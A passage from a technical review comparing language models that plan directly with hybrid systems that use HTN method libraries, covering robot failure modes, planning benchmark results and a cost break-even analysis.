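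Human judges rated the system successful in 86% of 24 scenarios. In 16, the user asked for a simple placement, in five for something broader, such as making a bowl of fruit, and in three for something impossible, which the system recognised every time. A program simulated the picking and placing, so the figure measures only the system's choice of steps.

The system was also tested on a physical robot, but only for picking up objects. It chose the right object and the right steps in every trial. The failures came from motion planning and camera calibration, so even a perfect method library would not have prevented them. The arm bumped into another object while reaching for an apple, and grasping a can sometimes needed a small manual correction.

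*Video-to-BT* (2025) also describes itself as hierarchical. A vision-language model splits an assembly video into subtasks, from which the system builds a behaviour tree, and it produces a new plan when execution fails. The tree usefully reacts to changes in the scene during execution, but this doesn't show that the plan is correct.

*IMR-LLM* (2026), a system that writes programs for several industrial robots, uses something closer to a method library. A language model uses example programs to build a tree of ways to carry out each operation. For example, photographing a part takes different steps when the camera is mounted on a bracket than when the robot holds it. For each new operation, the language model picks one branch and writes code that follows it. An HTN planner would choose by testing each branch's conditions, and could backtrack from a bad choice.

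*Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) uses a language model to run manufacturing steps through tool servers, without a formal model. It leaves reliability as an open problem.

| System | What is hierarchical | What chooses or checks the plan |
|---|---|---|
| LODGE, 2025 | Actions that split into smaller planning problems | A language model chooses; a domain model and a simulator check |
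| LODGE, 2026 follow-up | The same | A classical planner chooses; the environment checks |
| TAPAS | Nothing | A symbolic planner chooses |
| The industrial assembly framework | An HTN that a language model writes | A symbolic planner checks |
| E-UHTP | An HTN from annotated videos | An HTN planner chooses |
| The dual-prompt system | Two layers of prompts | A language model chooses |
| Video-to-BT | Subtasks in a behaviour tree | A vision-language model chooses |

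### Recurring failures, and what the method library can prevent

| Failure | How it shows | What a better method library can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong initial state | The gripper closes on nothing, or the robot leaves behind an object that the camera missed | Add a second look before each grasp, but not improve the camera |
| Missing physical condition | The plan is valid, but no path exists or a part doesn't fit | Prevent it, if someone knows the condition and the robot can test it |
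| Unsafe order | The robot opens a clamp while a worker is still fastening the part | Prevent it, for actions that are in the plan |
| Stale plan | The robot reaches for a part that a worker has already fitted | Help after replanning, with methods for half-finished work |
| Slow replanning | The robot stands still while people wait | Shorten the wait by avoiding language-model calls |

Perception errors can give the planner a wrong initial state. Źróbek and colleagues measured how much the chosen position varied when they repeated a request. It hardly varied for "on top", but for "behind" the average variance was 0.76 square metres, a standard deviation of about 87 centimetres, which is more than the depth of many tables. Because they had set the language model to give its most likely answer each time, they attribute most of the variation to the software that detects objects and estimates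 their positions.

Missed objects are harder to notice than misplaced ones. If the camera software overlooks a crumpled piece of paper, the planner's state doesn't contain it, and the goal "all rubbish is in the box" can evaluate to true with the paper still on the table. This happened in a case study, *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), where a remote operator took control of the robot and picked up the paper. The operator also recovered a bottle that the robot had dropped, then reported what had happened so that the language model could replan. The robot made more progress with this help than on its own. To catch missed objects, a method library can include a final subtask that photographs the area and asks a person to confirm that nothing was overlooked.

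Missing physical conditions cause the failures that a method library prevents best. A method with an align step would have prevented HiTAMP's failed insertion, and the clear-first method handles the blocked books. A simulator can expose conditions that nobody thought of, but only if it represents them. One that treats every parcel as a rigid box won't show that the vase is too slippery to grip. Known failures of this kind belong in the tests for the domain model.

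**Unsafe order.** Total order is the simplest protection, because the planner then can't insert "open the clamp" between two fastening steps. If the system also uses gap filling, the ordering rule should be a precondition of the dangerous action, for the same reason as the parcel inspection. Neither measure covers movements that aren't in the plan. In the remote-assistance study, two robots collided while the operator was moving one back to its starting posture. Preventing such collisions requires a check in the controller, which applies no matter who gives the command.

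**Stale plans.** A planner tests conditions against its own prediction of the state, which a worker can make wrong at any time. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes an HTN planner that produced plans respecting social rules but assumed that the person would follow them, so it could not adapt during the work. To avoid this, the system should retest each action's preconditions with fresh measurements just before the robot carries it out, as behaviour trees routinely do. When a test fails, the system should keep as much of the old plan as it can, because workers have already arranged their own work around it. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) takes this approach after a person intervenes in a joint assembly.

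Replanning can fail if the method library only covers the assembly from the beginning. For example, if a worker has already placed the bulb in the base, no method applies and the planner reports failure. An empty method for each step that may already be finished, like those for a parcel that has already arrived, lets the planner skip that step.

With GPT-4.1 mini, LODGE averaged 14 rounds of replanning and 188,000 input tokens per household task. That may be acceptable overnight in a simulator, but it is too slow beside a moving conveyor belt. The follow-up to LODGE reuses each decomposed action for new objects without further language-model calls, much as Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner reuses methods. An HTN planner with a complete method library also avoids these calls, but checking the geometry of each new shelf arrangement still takes time. A builder can therefore do the slow learning in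 simulation, have an expert review the resulting methods, and let the robot on the line use only those. If none of them applies, the robot stops in a safe position and calls a worker.

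## Comparing a hybrid with a language model that plans alone

In LODGE's logistics tests, a language model with simulator feedback but no domain model solved almost as many tasks as the full system. If a language model can come that close alone, a planner and a method library may not be worth building for a company.

### The case for an outside verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can supply the knowledge planning requires, but can't reliably assemble it into a sequence in which no step interferes with another, or check the result. This knowledge covers the actions, their effects and the standard recipes for a job, which include HTN methods.

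In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan, a set of critics tests it, and a controller turns their objections into the next prompt. Hard critics, such as the validator VAL, test correctness. Soft critics judge matters such as style and can themselves be language models. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so the plan is correct according to the critics' domain model. Finding a plan still depends on the language model, because most critics only reject plans or comment on them. People help once per domain, to get the domain model right, and once per problem, to complete the request.

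With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a logistics domain, but only to about 10% in Blocksworld with disguised names. But when GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to a puzzle similar to map colouring, it rejected correct ones and ended with fewer right answers than on its first attempt.

The planner in an HTN hybrid builds the plan, while the critics in LLM-Modulo only judge plans that the language model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues chose critics because a planner can handle only requests that its input language can express, and because several critics are easier to combine than several planners. They concede that a conventional planner may use orders of magnitude fewer resources on problems it can solve.

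### The case against a hand-built hierarchy

One argument in the 2024 paper is that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning. The argument applies to a language model that answers immediately, but reasoning models first write out intermediate working, which can grow with the problem. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of working per step of the shortest plan across a very wide range of Blocksworld problems.

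If such a language model can plan, a company could write only the operators and a goal, let the language model propose a plan, and check it with VAL. Without methods, the company would avoid failures caused by gaps in the method library, such as the one when truckA starts at the airport, and would have no hierarchy to revise when the work changes.

Advocates of hybrids and of language models that plan alone both accept an outside check on the plan, so they disagree about what the hierarchical methods add to that check. Methods can require a step that no operator requires, and they can guide the search. Only the value of guiding the search depends on how well language models plan.

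### How far direct planning has come

L2HP takes its test problems from PlanBench, which was hard for language models in 2024. Of the six models that Kambhampati and colleagues list, the best solved 59% of 600 Blocksworld problems, and none solved more than 4.3% of the disguised versions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 later solved 97.8% of the undisguised problems.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer language models planning alone with the same models in a pipeline. In the pipeline, the language model writes PDDL files, a planner solves them, and specialised prompts repair the files over several rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems.

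| PlanBench domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, names disguised | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, names disguised | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The planner made a large difference to GPT-5.4's scores and none to Gemini's. However, the GPT-5.4 baseline looks suspiciously weak. GPT-5.4 averaged 28% without the planner, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Different settings, such as the amount of reasoning allowed, could explain part of this gap. The scoring was also unreliable, because GPT-5-mini judged each plan against a reference answer. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for GPT-5.4 without the planner varied by 6.8 points on average and by up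 to 12.

Adding a planner can make performance worse. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes to marked places, the pipeline cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%, though it raised GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. In *SokoBench* (2026), a similar arrangement using a domain file that people had written and verified was considerably slower than reasoning alone.

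Corrêa and colleagues provide better evidence from tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best conventional planner. They created 45 new tasks per domain, gave each language model one attempt per task without tools, and checked every plan with VAL. The planners had 30 minutes per task.

| Domain | Best planner overall (Scorpion Maidu) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
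| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

The language model did best where the same routine repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner, and the planner was far ahead in Miconic and Rovers. A different choice of domains could therefore have reversed the ranking. The two were nearly even in Transport, the domain closest to parcel delivery.

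### What still fails

Disguised names hurt most language models more than they hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini's working showed that it often recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it lost only seven of 141 tasks.

Language models that plan alone fail abruptly on larger problems. Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig out a growing number of blocks and build a tower from them. It solved some with more than 100 blocks to dig out, while the conventional planners failed at about 25 or more. When they restated the problems as abstract graphs, the model began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. Wrong answers tended to come with the longest written reasoning, which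 suggests a limit on how much the model can write before it must answer.

This comparison favours the language model in two ways. The planners had only 60 seconds, and the problems can be solved with a simple recipe of uncovering each block and then stacking from the bottom up. An HTN planner given that recipe as a few methods would need little search, but the study did not include one. The claim that successful plans were optimal should also be treated with caution, since Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in this set but only 21% optimally.

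Other tests break planning into smaller questions. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains open-ended questions for 13 domains and programs that check the answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open-weight language models on 1,040 of these questions. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3.5-27B, first with written reasoning alone and then when it had to write a program that lists the possible states.

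| Question | In the parcel domain | Reasoning | Own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does this plan first fail? | The truck unloads a parcel it never loaded | 93.1 | 55.4 |
| What does this action change? | The effects of loading a parcel | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Which fact can never become true? | A truck is in the other city | 56.9 | 35.4 |
| Which fact must every plan make true? | The parcel is in a plane | 53.8 | 22.3 |
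| Which actions are possible now? | Every legal load and drive | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| Which action can never become possible? | Unloading truckA in city B | 6.9 | 7.7 |

A fairly small open-weight language model now does better at finding the first failure than o1-mini, which scored 78% in 2025. Questions about everything that could happen remain much harder. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved the step-by-step skills but hardly helped with these questions. When the language model wrote a program, its score fell on every question in the table except the last, where it rose by less than a point. Most failures came from programs that described the problem or listed its states incorrectly. In the 325 cases where the program listed the states correctly, every final answer was right.

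The last row of the table gives builders reason to be cautious about impossible requests. To know that no plan exists, a system has to rule out every possible plan, which a complete planner does by exhausting its search. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary language models, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown.

### Planning directly or writing a formal model

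Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation*, compared two uses of the same language model. As a planner, the model writes the actions directly from a task description. As a formalizer, it writes a PDDL domain and problem, which a conventional planner then solves. They tested four open-weight models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5-Air) on four domains with 100 problems each, and used VAL to check every plan against the correct PDDL files.

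The main comparison covers eight combinations of language model and domain, with Blocksworld and Logistics as the domains. With one call each, the formalizer did better in five and the language model planning alone did better in three. With a second call, in which the language model revised its PDDL or converted it from a Python version, the best formalizer did better in all eight. Allowing three calls, two of them for revisions, gave the best result in six.

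The second call did more than give the model another attempt. In a control test, the researchers generated two separate PDDL drafts and counted a success if either worked. Revising one draft did better in every case but one. However, they didn't give the language model that planned directly a second call, and they picked the best formalizer after seeing the results. The eight wins therefore don't show that formalizing beats a direct planner that receives VAL's feedback and tries again.

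Problem size also affected the two uses differently. The researchers gave two of the language models Blocksworld problems with 10 to 50 blocks, ten at each size. The direct planner's success rate halved by about 20 blocks and reached zero near 50. The single-call formalizer's rate fell by no more than 20 percentage points over the whole range. The two-call versions started higher but declined faster. A formalizer must list more facts as the problem grows, but the rules stay the same length, and the conventional planner does the search.

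The collapse at 50 blocks is a limit of these language models rather than of direct planning in general, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks in a set that ran up to 477 blocks. Formalizing also requires a sufficiently capable model. In *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang, 2025), Qwen3 8B produced almost no correct PDDL with any technique tested, while feedback roughly doubled the success rate of the 32B version. Forcing a language model to follow PDDL's grammar removed every syntax error, but 98% of the files still had semantic errors.

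### A fair comparison

A company can avoid most of these problems in its own trial by running four systems on the same cases:

- the language model alone, with VAL checking its plans and returning errors;
- the same, with the method library included in the prompt as text;
- the hybrid;
- an HTN planner with a hand-written library, if one exists.

A language model that gets the experts' advice but plans alone is easy to leave out of the comparison. If it does as well as the hybrid, the benefit came from the advice and not from the planner's search.

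The trial then needs a few rules.

1. Every system that uses a language model gets the same one, with the same settings, tools, number of retries and token limit. A pipeline with four rounds should not face a single attempt.
2. An independent simulator decides whether a plan succeeds. Someone other than the author of the domain model should write it, or it may share the domain model's mistakes. It also has to test mandatory steps, such as the inspection before a flight.
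3. The cases are new, and each appears once with its real names and once with random ones. The random version has to change the names everywhere, including in the method library.
4. The cases grow until every system fails, and some have no solution.
5. The report counts correct plans, wrong plans, refusals and timeouts separately.
6. The totals include the hours spent writing, testing and correcting the domain model, as well as the cost of every query.

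The fifth rule can change which system looks better. Suppose that on 100 jobs, the language model alone gets 92 right and 8 wrong without anyone noticing, while the hybrid gets 86 right and 1 wrong and refuses 13. The language model has the higher success rate. But if a wrong delivery costs $200 and a refusal costs $10 of a clerk's time, the language model's failures cost $1,600 and the hybrid's cost $330.

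### A break-even sum

The library pays for itself after N cases, where

N = extra authoring cost ÷ (cost per case without the library − cost per case with it).

The calculation below uses invented but plausible figures, which a company should replace with its own. An expert costs $60 an hour. Both systems need operators and tests, which take 8 hours ($480). The hybrid also needs methods, which take another 16 hours ($960). A typical job has 100 actions.

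At Bohnet and colleagues' rate of 47 tokens per step, a language model uses 4,700 tokens to reason through a 100-step job. Writing out the plan might take 1,500 more. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that is about 6 cents, or 10 cents with the prompt and an occasional retry. The hybrid needs one short call to translate the request, which costs 2 cents, and its planner costs almost nothing to run.

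Operators can only enforce rules that someone has written into them, so the company may also want a person to read each plan that the language model writes alone. The third row includes two minutes ($2) per plan for this. The hybrid's reviewer has already approved the methods.

| System | Total for 10 cases | Total for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with VAL | $481 | $580 |
| Hybrid | $1,440 | $1,460 |
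| Language model with VAL, and a person reading each plan | $501 | $2,580 |

The library saves 8 cents a case on queries, so it would take 12,000 cases to recover the cost of the methods from queries alone. If the library also replaces the reading, it saves $2.08 a case and breaks even at about 460 cases. For 10 cases, it would not recover its cost even if it replaced the reading. For 1,000 cases, it would do so only if it replaced the reading.

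The query price is a fairly minor factor. Even if the language model used 65,536 tokens of working, the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached on disguised tasks, a plan would cost about 66 cents, less than a minute of the expert's time. A conventional planner may still have an advantage in speed and energy, since it typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core.

Authoring time and changes to the work matter much more. If a language model drafts the methods and the expert needs only 4 hours to correct them, the library breaks even at about 115 cases. If the work changes every 100 cases and each change takes 3 hours of revision, the saving shrinks to 28 cents per case and the library needs about 3,400 cases to break even.

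The comparison can include the cost of undetected errors in the same way. If the language model alone makes an undetected mistake in 1% of cases and each mistake costs $200, that adds $2 a case, the same as the cost of the reading. A fault in a method is different, because it can recur in every case that uses the method until someone finds it.

### Hybrids tested with older language models

Many published hybrids were tested with language models well behind the current best, often on a few familiar domains. Their results can therefore overstate or understate the advantage of a hybrid over a current language model that plans alone.

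| System | Language model in the main test | Conclusion that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| L2HP | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language models rarely write an HDDL file that a planner can load |
| ChatHTN and its learner | GPT-4-turbo | Large gaps in a library are much harder to fill than small ones |
| ProcLLM | gpt-oss-120b and versions of Nemotron 70b | Dividing a job into subtasks greatly raises success |
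| LODGE, 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | A language model alone solves almost none of the tasks |

A stronger language model would write better files, so L2HP's result probably understates what a hybrid can do now. It would also complete more of the undivided jobs, so ProcLLM's result probably overstates the value of its hierarchy. ChatHTN's soundness proof, by contrast, holds for any language model.

La and colleagues compared method libraries with one another, and Meneguzzi and colleagues compared generated heuristics with conventional ones. Neither of these newer studies compared a language model planning alone with the same model working with an HTN planner. Corrêa and colleagues tested language models planning directly, but on classical problems, in which any sequence that reaches the goal counts as a success. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that a language model would follow a company's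 prescribed procedure.
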